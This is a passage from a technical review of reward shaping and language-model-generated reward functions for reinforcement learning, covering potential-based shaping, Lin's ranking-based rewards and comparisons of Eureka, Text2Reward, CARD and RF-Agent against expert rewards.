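Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and proposed a safe alternative. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. The agent then receives an added reward for each change in potential:

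$$B(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted total of these added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the agent gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ on arriving in a state and loses the same amount on leaving it, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the last term is zero, the added rewards change every policy's return by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the shift is the same for all policies and the best policy remains the best. Klassen adds that the same shift applies from every state, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

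The result depends on the last term disappearing. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. With $\gamma = 1$, every policy must eventually reach a final state that gives no more reward, and that state's potential must be zero. The added reward must also use the same discount factor as the agent.

Reward shaping needs more care in tasks that end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) demonstrates this with a choice between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the first yields $0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 990$ and entering the second yields $100 + 9.9 = 109.9$, so the agent prefers the first despite its lower original reward. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever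 an episode stops, including at a time limit.

For the robot, suppose the potential is 0.02 for each step of progress towards the goal, and zero at the goal itself. The first step adds $0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0198$ to the reward, and each of the next eight adds slightly less than the one before. The tenth step subtracts 0.18, which cancels the earlier gains after discounting. Going forward and then back adds 0.0198 and then subtracts 0.02 one step later, which is also 0.0198 after discounting, so the two cancel.

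| Added reward | Return for reaching the goal on step 10 | Return for circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.02 per forward step | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Potential-based | 0.91 | 0 |

### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but an agent may still take a long time to find it, depending on the choice of potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be $V^*$ itself. The best action in each state would then have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent could compare actions after a single step.

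$V^*$ is unknown until the task is solved, but an approximation can speed up learning. In one experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent crossed a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The paper's abstract reports substantial reductions in learning time from potentials of this kind.

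A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, as Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) acknowledge in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. For example, if the potential is highest in a dead end, the agent will go there first and may spend most of its training there. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most earlier studies that reported faster convergence used grid worlds or systems with few dimensions, while most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping without the guarantee.

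### Free-form generated rewards

Language models usually write free-form rewards, such as a bonus for being near a target or for picking up a key. Wang and colleagues state that their generated functions carry no guarantee, because nothing forces the functions into the potential-based form. Even a one-time bonus can make the agent prefer a different route. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for delaying the end of the episode. Wang and colleagues observed this fault in their experiments and call it reward flooding.

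A reward can lack the guarantee and still be sound. Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward that is not potential-based can produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows something more about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people sometimes misread this to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based. In the robot example, a flat bonus of 0.01 per step is not potential-based, yet going straight to the goal remains the best policy.

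Eureka also differs from classical shaping because the generated function replaces the environment's reward instead of adding to it, so there is no original reward whose best policy it could preserve. The outer search is the safeguard, but it can detect a circling robot only if the task metric penalises circling.

A designer who wants a guarantee that shaping won't change the best policy could ask the language model to write only $\Phi$, then have a fixed program compute $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and add it to a trusted task reward. The model's code could then help the agent learn faster but could not give it a new objective. For example, if the task reward ignores jerky movement, no potential can make smooth movement part of the best policy. A generated reward that uncovers a hidden objective, a consideration missing from the hand-crafted reward, has to change which policy is best, which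 potential-based shaping prevents.

### Reward scale and gradient updates

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the best policy, but it can change training. Algorithms such as PPO adjust the policy in the direction of the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. Rewards ten times as large make the advantages, and therefore the gradient, ten times as large. With a fixed learning rate, plain gradient ascent then takes steps ten times as long and may overshoot. With very small rewards, it may hardly move.

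PPO's clipping limits the harm from larger rewards, and many implementations also divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, which cancels the effect of reward scale on them. But these implementations usually train a second network to predict returns, and its squared error grows a hundredfold when rewards grow tenfold. If the two networks share layers, that error can outweigh the policy's part of the update. Scale also affects algorithms that give the agent a bonus for continuing to try varied actions, since a fixed bonus matters less when the other rewards are larger.

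The influence of each term in a reward function depends on how much it varies with the agent's actions. A constant reward of 3 per step cancels out of the advantage if all episodes have the same length. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the same constant rewards the agent for staying away from the goal.

Potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but they can give the agent a large penalty for reaching the goal. If the potential just before the goal is 5 and the goal reward is 1, the agent receives $1 - 5 = -4$ on the final step. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by keeping the potential below the goal reward.

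A reward's scale can therefore also make it suit a particular set-up, the problem that Booth and colleagues call overfitting. A fair comparison of convergence speed would normalise both rewards or tune the learning rate for each.

### Lin's rewards from unreliable rankings

A language model that supplies judgments about states will get some of them wrong. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a reward that shrinks towards zero where the model contradicts itself. The language model compares pairs of consecutive states and picks the one closer to completing the task. A small neural network then learns a score $\sigma(s)$ for each state such that the probability of the model preferring state $a$ to state $b$ is

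$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma(a) - \sigma(b))}}.$$

The agent's reward at each step is the change in score, $\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$. The rankings use states sampled before policy training begins, so the agent never waits for the language model. However, the reward is a neural network rather than readable code.

To detect unreliable answers, Lin asks the same question several times. If a share $c$ of the answers prefers $a$, the training loss for that pair is

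$$-c \log p - (1-c)\log(1-p).$$

This is smallest when $p = c$, which means that

$$\sigma(a) - \sigma(b) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

If nine answers in ten prefer $a$, the two scores differ by about 2.2. At six in ten they differ by 0.4, and at five in ten they are equal. By Lin's theorem, the two scores converge as the answers approach an even split, so the reward for moving between the two states approaches zero, which neither guides nor misleads the agent.

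The theorem does not cover a model that makes the same mistake every time. If nine in ten of the model's answers rank the worse state higher, the reward is as large as before but favors the worse state.

Lin calls this reward potential-based, but it lacks the factor $\gamma$ and is used alone rather than added to a task reward. Müller and Kudenko observe that an earlier version of the method can learn suboptimal policies for this reason. However, if the reward included $\gamma$, the final score were zero and there were no task reward, every policy would earn the same return and the agent would have nothing to learn. Without $\gamma$, the return depends on which states the agent visits and when.

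Lin tested the method with PPO on three grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, using five seeds each, and mainly compared it with a direct reward, which gives the agent the score itself at every step. As with the step bonus, an agent near the goal may collect more reward by waiting than by finishing. Lin normalised the direct rewards and, in five of the six environments, subtracted a constant step penalty from both kinds of reward to discourage reward hacking. The score-difference method still needed this penalty but was less sensitive to its size.

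The results depended on the language model. GPT-4 ranked 98% to 100% of the grid-world pairs correctly, and Llama-3 70B ranked 89% to 93%. With either model, agents trained on score differences learned fastest and reached the highest final reward in the grid worlds. Mixtral ranked only 60% to 76% of the pairs correctly, and Llama-3 8B only 54% to 69%. With a single answer per pair, neither of these weaker models produced a successful policy in the two grid worlds with locked doors. On the control tasks, score differences mostly matched or slightly beat direct rewards, but direct rewards did better in some cases with the weaker models.

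Asking about each pair repeatedly helped. With five answers per pair from Mixtral, agents rewarded using score differences learned fastest and earned the most reward in all four environments tested. In a simulated test on the hardest grid world, agents learned almost optimal policies from rankings that were only 60% accurate when each pair had ten rankings.

That last result is the least certain to carry over to real models. Lin produced the errors by flipping correct answers at random, separately in each copy of the data. With independent errors at that rate, ten answers favour the right state 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time and favour the wrong one 17% of the time. A real model may repeat its mistakes, in which case extra questions add little. The Mixtral experiment is better evidence because its errors came from an actual model.

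### Keeping the guarantee with model-made potentials

Hounwanou and colleagues keep the environment's reward and use a language model's judgments as a potential. The model scores progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. They argue that even badly wrong scores leave the best policy unchanged, and they confirm this for four potentials in a three-state problem.

As written, however, their method does not guarantee this in tasks that end, because it never sets the final potential to zero. With scores that can't be negative, the agent could still prefer the wrong ending, as in Grześ's example. Changing the subgoal also breaks the telescoping, because the agent gains a state's potential under the old subgoal when it arrives and loses the state's potential under the new subgoal when it leaves. Both faults are easy to repair. Their training experiment provides no evidence about learning speed,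 because they switched the shaping off to avoid making about two language model calls per step.

Müller and Kudenko do set the final potential to zero. In their method, a vision-language model, which reads images and text, compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal. A network learns scores from these choices, and the potential is the score mapped to the range 0 to 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1. Unlike an offline reward designer, the vision-language model keeps supplying new comparisons while the policy trains. STO-RL and medR, two methods for learning from logged data, also use potentials.

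In all seven robot-arm tasks, the potential improved on the sparse reward, though only slightly in two where the model's choices were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task, the model chose correctly only 59% of the time, yet the agent reached the best policy faster than with a human-written dense reward. Adding the learned scores directly to the sparse reward, without the potential-based form, interfered with learning on three tasks.

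Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 policies at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. More accurate choices generally led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% upwards. When most choices were wrong, agents tended to start out worse than with the sparse reward alone, but they learned to open the door even at 0% accuracy.

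## Robot simulation experiments against expert-written rewards

Researchers cannot predict from theory how much a particular generated reward will help, so they have trained simulated robots on generated and expert-written rewards and compared the results. The first experiments date from 2023, and all used OpenAI's GPT-4. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, tested a system of that name on 17, and Song and colleagues tested theirs on nine. Each group compared its rewards with ones that specialists had already published for the same tasks. They mostly measured how often the trained robots succeeded, so there is less evidence on convergence speed and even less on stability.

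### Success rates

Eureka's tasks cover ten types of robot and come from two benchmarks. The Isaac set has nine tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The Dexterity set has 20 tasks for a pair of five-fingered hands, such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote a dense reward for each one. Both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have learned much about them.

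Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the expert rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 24 of 29 in total.

The 52% comes from a score that puts tasks with different units on one scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{F_{\text{generated}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{expert}} - F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

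Each $F$ is the task metric that a policy reaches after training on the generated reward, the expert's reward or, for $F_{\text{sparse}}$, the task metric itself. If these three policies reach 8, 6 and 2 respectively, the score is $(8-2)/(6-2) = 1.5$, which is 50% higher than the expert's score of 1.

The score can become very large when the expert's reward barely improves on the sparse one, because the denominator is then close to zero. One generated reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limit each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. In a 29-task average, this would reduce the contribution of a score of 11.98 from 0.41 to 0.10. The limit also raises negative scores to zero, which helps Eureka. The 52% depends partly on these limits, so it is only a rough guide to the improvement.

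Ma and colleagues scored generated and expert rewards the same way, taking the best of ten checkpoints from each of five fresh training runs and averaging the results. However, the generated reward was the best from five separate searches, while the benchmark supplied only one expert reward per task.

Text2Reward involves much less search. In the main comparison, GPT-4 writes a reward once, and its only feedback is error messages from code that fails to run. The 17 tasks all involve manipulation, such as opening a drawer or pushing a chair. On 13 of them, the generated rewards led to success rates and convergence speeds similar to or better than those achieved with the experts' rewards. On four tasks, a generated reward outperformed the expert's in either convergence speed or success rate.

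Some of these rewards draw on expert work, because one version of the method includes an expert-written reward for a similar task in the prompt. *DrS* (2024), which presents a rival method, lists a pool of such example code and access to the task's source code among Text2Reward's assumptions.

The published rewards for pushing a chair show how much an example can contribute. Given an example, GPT-4 wrote a reward that penalises large actions with a weight of one millionth, weights the chair's tilt by 0.2 and uses a clipped logarithm of the distance to the chair. The expert's reward for the same task does all three in the same way. Xie and colleagues had removed the expert's reward from the pool of examples, so the details probably came from a related task by the same benchmark designers. The version written without an example is a better test of what the language model can do alone.

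Xie and colleagues also generated rewards for six movements of simulated one-legged and four-legged robots, including flips and waving a leg. They watched 100 recordings of each movement and judged 94% to 100% of them successful. These tasks had no expert-written rewards, so the results show that the method can produce new behaviours but not how its rewards compare with an expert's.

Song and colleagues show most directly what happens between the first draft of a reward and the final version. The percentages below are success rates over 100 trials.

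| Robot and task | First draft | After revision | Expert reward | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: catch a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Arm: balance a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Arm: push a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Four-legged robot: hold a set speed | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Four-legged robot: run | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
| Four-legged robot: walk to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
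| Quadcopter: hover | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Quadcopter: cross a wind field | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadcopter: hold a set speed | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

The revised rewards did better than the experts' on six tasks, equally well on two and slightly worse on ball pushing, although Song and colleagues describe them as matching or surpassing the manual rewards on every task. Most of the differences are small. With 100 trials, a success rate of 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the difference between 98% and 95% could easily be due to chance. The trials vary only the starting state, so they don't show whether a policy trained with another seed would do as well. Since the search stops as soon as a policy reaches 95%, one lucky set of trials could end it too early.

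The results support the claim that generated rewards can compete with expert-written ones on final success, but they are weaker evidence that generated rewards are generally better.

### What revision adds

The average success rate in Song and colleagues' table is 23% for first-draft rewards and 97% after revision. For the running robot, the first reward put too much weight on balance, so the robot moved too slowly. The model then increased the weight on forward speed and added a penalty for large actions, which raised the success rate from 10% to 90%. The robot still made aggressive movements, so a second revision strengthened the penalties for large actions and sideways drift, bringing the success rate to 98%.

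These first drafts were weaker than Text2Reward's, which often matched expert rewards immediately. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues describe the environment as Python classes and list helper functions, such as ones for measuring distances, while Song and colleagues only describe the available variables in words. One of Song and colleagues' published prompts also appears to contain a copying error, because it gives the goal of the wind-field task as pushing a ball into a hole. The type of task also matters, as Wang and colleagues later found in grid-world experiments that single drafts were most reliable on straightforward tasks with clear subgoals.

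Eureka's rewards also started out worse than the experts', on average, but overtook them in later rounds. To test whether revision caused the improvement, Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. The two rounds produced better rewards on both benchmarks. The test is fair because the total number of candidates is the same, but it covers only the first two of Eureka's five rounds, so it doesn't show how well 80 first drafts would do against a full search.

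The feedback also matters. Without reward reflection, the score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the greatest loss on robots with many joints and sensors. For this comparison, Ma and colleagues averaged over separate searches instead of keeping the best one.

Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 also lowered the scores, but Eureka still matched or exceeded the expert rewards on most Isaac tasks. Its search can evidently make up for some weakness in the model. Text2Reward has no such search and depended more on the model. With Text2Reward, GPT-4's rewards gave higher success rates on most tasks than rewards from Llama 2 and Code Llama, two open models of the time.

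A person can also supply the feedback. Xie and colleagues tested this on a task where a robot arm must stack one cube on another and let go. They wrote the feedback themselves but looked only at the video and the learning curve, as if they were users who could not read code.

In one published example, the robot stacked the cube but held on to it. At each step, the robot earned up to 3 for holding the cube in place, and 5 once it had released the cube and the cube lay still. Letting go could make the cube fall, which would lose most of the 3. After a comment that the robot should release the cube, GPT-4 rewrote the reward to give about 5 for holding the cube still in the right place and 10 after release. The robot then succeeded some of the time. A second comment was that the reward should be denser so that the robot would succeed more reliably.

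Two rounds of feedback raised success on this task from zero to nearly 100% for rewards that GPT-4 had first written with an expert example, and raised it less for rewards first written without one. Each curve comes from only three samples, but the difference suggests that feedback works best when the first draft already has the right stages.

### Fixed templates and free-form code

An earlier system gave the language model much less freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, introduced a method known as L2R, which makes two calls to the language model. The first call fills in a template that describes the robot's motion in words. The second turns the description into calls to ready-made reward functions. The reward always has the form

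$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

where $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, such as a certain body height. The function $n_i$ turns the difference into a penalty of zero or more, and $w_i$ is its weight. The model chooses the terms, targets and weights but can't invent a new kind of term.

L2R originally used model predictive control instead of reinforcement learning. In this method, a planner simulates a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. L2R solved 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model called ready-made movement skills. The template helped because it prompted the model to include necessary steps. Without it, the model often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand to the handle. These results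 show that a language model can translate instructions into usable goals, but they include no comparison with expert rewards and no training curves.

Ma and colleagues adapted L2R for reinforcement learning and used it as a baseline for Eureka. They modelled most of L2R's ready-made functions on terms from the experts' rewards, which gave it an advantage. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on robots with many joints. It also did worse than Eureka's first round, when both methods had tried the same number of rewards, so Eureka's later revisions do not explain the whole difference.

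One L2R reward for the running humanoid set targets of 1.1 for torso height, 3.6 for speed and 0 for heading. Its normalised score was 0.0, no better than training on the task metric directly. The task was to run as fast as possible, but the speed term penalises any difference from 3.6, so the humanoid would reduce its reward by running faster than that.

L2R also has difficulty with tasks that have several stages, because it can only add up all its reward terms from the start. In one Dexterity task, the robot must hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other before pouring. The expert's reward adds the term for bringing the spout to the bucket only when both hands are close to the handles. One of L2R's rewards for this task led to 7% success, though the expert's reward led to only 11%.

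Xie and colleagues tested the effect of this format more directly. They took expert-written rewards for six tasks and removed every "if" and "else", leaving a plain sum of terms. On the three easier tasks, the altered rewards performed about as well as rewards GPT-4 wrote without an example. On the three harder tasks, they failed. An expert had chosen the terms, so poor choices by a language model can't explain the failure. The test may exaggerate the problem, since weights that suit a staged reward may not suit a plain sum.

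Yu and colleagues restricted the reward to make the generated code more reliable, accepting that this ruled out rewards that change over time. Eureka and Text2Reward let the model write ordinary code, which allows staged rewards but also many more mistakes.

### Pen spinning and a real robot arm

Ma and colleagues also used Eureka for a task that had no expert reward, in which a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen in a repeating pattern. They trained the hand in two steps, an approach called a curriculum. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka designed for this. It then trained with the same reward on the fixed sequence of orientations that made up the spin.

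The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained on the sequence from the beginning could not complete even one cycle, and neither could one trained only on the random orientations. The generated reward was therefore not enough without the human-designed curriculum. Ma and colleagues did not try a human-written reward with the same curriculum, so the experiment demonstrates a new skill but does not show that the skill required a generated reward.

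Xie and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm, which picked up and stacked cubes. The arm needed minor calibration, and a depth camera and an image-segmentation model located the cubes. They provide images and videos but no success rates, so the demonstration shows that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is. They also report no comparison with policies trained on expert rewards.

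### Convergence speed

Eureka's best evidence on learning speed is a set of training curves in the appendix, averaged over the 20 Dexterity tasks. Ma and colleagues report that policies trained with Eureka's rewards learned from fewer interactions than those trained with the experts' rewards or any other baseline. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025) list sample efficiency among the improvements from both Eureka and Text2Reward in their survey of the field, *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*.

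Average curves, however, combine learning speed with final performance. If one reward leads to 80% success and another to 40%, and both reach half of their final level after the same number of steps, the curve for the better reward could be higher throughout even though neither policy approached its own limit faster. Only the better reward would reach 60%. Counting the steps needed to reach a set success rate on each task would make the comparison clearer.

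Xie and colleagues plot a separate learning curve for each task, with the average and standard deviation over five seeds. This is better evidence, though they compare the curves by eye instead of counting steps. Generated rewards led to faster learning than expert rewards on tasks including opening a cabinet door and pressing a handle.

Xie and colleagues also examined why the policy learned faster with the generated reward in the door task. The expert's reward had a final stage that encouraged the robot to steady the door. The generated reward left this stage out, so the policy had less to learn and finished the task slightly differently. The learning curves alone don't show whether this is an improvement. It is if the stage was unnecessary, but if the door needs to be steady, the policy learned faster because its goal was easier.

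Song and colleagues compare final success but not learning curves. Their program gives the language model the point at which the training reward stopped rising, but rewards with different scales and terms can level off at different times for reasons unrelated to the task.

The 2023 experiments make it plausible that generated rewards often speed up learning in simulated manipulation, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how much.

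### Stability and the best-checkpoint score

Ma and colleagues found that training on the Dexterity tasks was, on average, less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the experts'. This is the most direct evidence in the three papers on variation during training, and it goes against the claim that generated rewards make policies more stable.

Eureka's main scores can't show this problem because they use the best of ten checkpoints. A policy that rises steadily to 80% success and stays there would receive the same 80% score as one that reaches 80% halfway through training and then collapses to 10%.

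The rule can also give noisier training runs higher scores. If a policy's true success rate stays at 60% but each of ten checkpoints has an independent random error, the best checkpoint will average about 75% when the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and about 63% when it is 2 points. Ma and colleagues apply the same rule to every reward, but it may have raised Eureka's scores more if its individual runs fluctuated more. The averaged curves don't show how large this effect was.

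A practical argument for the rule is that an engineer can also save checkpoints and deploy the best one, if the simulator can measure real success. The score is then a reasonable estimate of the best policy a run can produce, but it does not show whether training would remain stable if it continued.

The appendix also reports the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Ma and colleagues calculated it from 100 runs, five for each Dexterity task. Eureka led on this measure, the mean, and the median, so its advantage probably did not come from a few extreme runs. But the interquartile mean measures typical performance, and two rewards can have the same one even if results vary much more for one than for the other. All 100 runs also used rewards that the searches had already selected, so they don't show how much the result would vary if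 the whole search were repeated.

Text2Reward's curves show the spread between five seeds. Xie and colleagues compare this spread only between language models, and GPT-4's rewards gave more consistent results than those from Llama 2 and Code Llama. They don't claim that the spread was smaller with generated rewards than with expert ones.

Song and colleagues' running robot is the clearest example for smoothness of behaviour. The language model's revised reward reduced the robot's aggressive movements. The final behaviour closely resembled that of the robot trained on the expert's reward, but was no smoother.

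### Training settings chosen for the expert rewards

All three groups used training settings that suited the expert rewards. Xie and colleagues tuned the settings to get the best results from the expert rewards, then used the same settings for the generated rewards. Song and colleagues did the same. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' PPO settings, which the benchmark designers had tuned for their own rewards.

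This counts in the method's favour. Booth and colleagues had shown that changing the discount factor or learning rate can completely reorder a set of reward functions. On one benchmark, Xie and colleagues ran PPO with a discount factor of 0.85, which leaves a reward 20 steps away with only about 4% of its value. A generated reward that relied on more distant events would have done badly there, though it might have worked well at 0.99. Ma and colleagues suggest that the tuned settings also explain Eureka's less smooth curves, but they did not retune PPO to check.

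The disadvantage is smaller than it appears for Eureka, because its search selects rewards that score well under those same settings. Song and colleagues' revisions can adapt to the settings in a similar way. Text2Reward's first drafts could not be adapted like this, which makes their results against the expert rewards more impressive. A fairer comparison would tune the settings separately for each reward, with the same amount of computation.

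### Later use of the 2023 experiments

Eureka became a common baseline. *RF-Agent* (2026) re-ran it on the same two benchmarks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because GPT-4 was expensive and no longer a mainstream choice. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) adapted it to simulated bodies with muscles and compared it with expert rewards and a method that gives the model video feedback. All the automatic methods in that comparison had the same number of rounds and candidates, so a larger search could not explain any difference between them. *ROOT* (2026) cites several other successors, including REvolve, which uses human feedback, and Auto MC-Reward, which writes dense rewards for Minecraft.

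*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the early systems produce complicated reward code and need human feedback or extensive search because they treat a task as a whole. It proposes dividing the task into short subtasks. The criticism applies more to Eureka, which searched up to 400 candidates per task, than to Text2Reward, which matched or beat the expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 tasks without human feedback.

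## Experiments comparing ways of searching for a better reward

Eureka may train policies on up to 400 candidate rewards before selecting one. Later systems try to find an equally good reward with fewer training runs, or a better one with the same number, and most use Eureka as the baseline.

Two kinds of speed matter in these comparisons. Search speed depends on how many candidate rewards a system has to try before one reaches a given score on the task metric. Policy learning speed depends on how much interaction an agent needs once the reward is fixed. Either can improve without the other. For example, a search could take two training runs to find a reward that the agent learns from slowly, or 500 runs to find one that it learns from quickly.

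### Rejecting a reward before training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, introduced CARD, which can reject a revised reward without training a policy on it. The language model writes one reward, and the program trains a policy on it and keeps recordings of successful and failed episodes. When the model revises the reward, the program works out what each recorded episode would have earned under the new code. The new reward passes if

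$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in episode $\tau$. In other words, every success must earn more per step than every failure. In practice the program relaxes this rule and accepts a ranking accuracy of 80%. If a reward fails, the model receives the accuracy and details of two episodes, then tries again.

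Sun and colleagues divide return by episode length because failed episodes usually last longer and could earn more for that reason alone. But the agent maximises its total return, so the test can miss a serious fault. For example, the earlier robot gets a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. Reaching the goal in ten steps returns 1.10, or 0.11 per step, while circling for 200 steps returns 1.73, or less than 0.01 per step. This reward passes the test even though circling earns a higher total return.

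Sun and colleagues tested CARD with GPT-4 on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, using two rounds of revision and five seeds. They judged from the learning curves that CARD matched or beat Eureka, Text2Reward and L2R on every task, and beat the expert reward on three. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, while Eureka used 663,000.

The total compute depends more on the number of training runs. CARD trains on one or two rewards before the final one. With only two revisions, the preference test can avoid at most one training run, so CARD needs fewer runs than Eureka mostly because it writes one candidate at a time instead of 16.

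A third round of revision clearly improved results on harder tasks such as unlocking a door, but it lowered success on pressing a handle and turning a tap. Sun and colleagues suggest that once a reward is good, further edits can damage it.

### Searching a tree of past attempts

Eureka builds each round on the best candidate from the previous one and forgets the rest. *RF-Agent* keeps every attempt in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. Each entry stores the code, a short statement of the idea behind it, the score and the training statistics. To choose which reward to revise next, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives each entry a priority:

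$$\tilde{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the entry's value on a scale from 0 to 1, and $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it. The term $v$ is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose one reward has a value of 0.8 after eight visits, another has 0.5 after one visit, and their parent has had nine visits. Leaving out $v$, their priorities at $\lambda = 1$ are 1.56 and 2.65, so the search picks the less visited reward. At $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 0.88 and 0.71, so it picks the one with the higher value. After each training run, the program also moves the value of earlier entries towards that of their best revision. A mediocre reward can therefore gain priority if its revisions work well.

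The program then prompts the model to make one of five kinds of edit: change the terms, change the numbers, borrow from high-scoring rewards, reason about the sequence of revisions so far, or write a structurally different reward.

*RF-Agent* gives each method the same number of candidate rewards, 80 for each of seven Isaac tasks and 512 for each of ten two-handed tasks. The baselines are Eureka and an automated version of REvolve, which combines and mutates a population of rewards. The scores below are averages over the Isaac tasks, scaled so that the sparse reward scores 0 and the expert's reward scores 1.

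| Language model | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |

Much of this difference comes from the cabinet task, where the expert reward (0.11) barely beat the sparse one (0.04). With GPT-4o, normalisation turns RF-Agent's score of 0.79 on this task into 10.7 and Eureka's 0.52 into 6.9. Over the other six tasks, RF-Agent averages about 1.34 and Eureka 1.19. With GPT-4o mini, the averages are 1.25 and 0.83, so tree search seems to help the weaker model more.

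The experiments on two-handed tasks used only GPT-4o mini. On three of these tasks, including stacking blocks and opening a bottle, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the expert reward's success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded that rate. In a separate test on three Isaac tasks, replacing RF-Agent's tree search with a greedy, depth-first or breadth-first search greatly reduced performance on at least one task in each case.

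RF-Agent's best score rises faster with each new candidate, and its chosen rewards also trained policies to higher success rates on the two-handed tasks. But it still trains a policy on every candidate, so 80 candidates take about as much computation as they do with Eureka.

### Recording which variables helped

A full history of reward code takes up a lot of space in a prompt. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) condense this history into a table with one row for each variable the simulator exposes. The table records how often earlier rewards used the variable and how much it contributed to success. The prompt encourages the language model to choose variables that have contributed a lot but it has rarely tried.

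The program calculates the contributions by dividing each policy's success rate equally among the variables in its reward. If a reward uses five variables and its policy succeeds 60% of the time, each variable receives 12 points, even if two of them had no effect. Over many candidates, useful variables should receive more credit than the others, but two that always appear together will receive the same credit.

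Heng and colleagues look for new variables in odd-numbered rounds. In even-numbered rounds, they keep the variables and change how the reward combines them, if the best policy has passed a set success rate. They also have a second language model compare the user's task description with the code that defines success, and rewrite the description to match the code.

They tested the method on Eureka's 20 two-handed tasks, using GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates, the same budget as a single Eureka search. It did better than Eureka on nine tasks, about as well on five and slightly worse on six. If the two methods were equally good, this one would still have about a 30% chance of winning at least nine of the 15 tasks that weren't ties, so the result is weak evidence of an overall advantage.

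Heng and colleagues blame the losses on success thresholds that were too high, which kept the search choosing new variables instead of refining a formula. With a threshold of 0.1, two of the six losing tasks became narrow wins (0.54 against 0.50 and 1.00 against 0.96). They found this setting after seeing the first results, so it needs testing on new tasks.

### Correcting weights without rewriting the code

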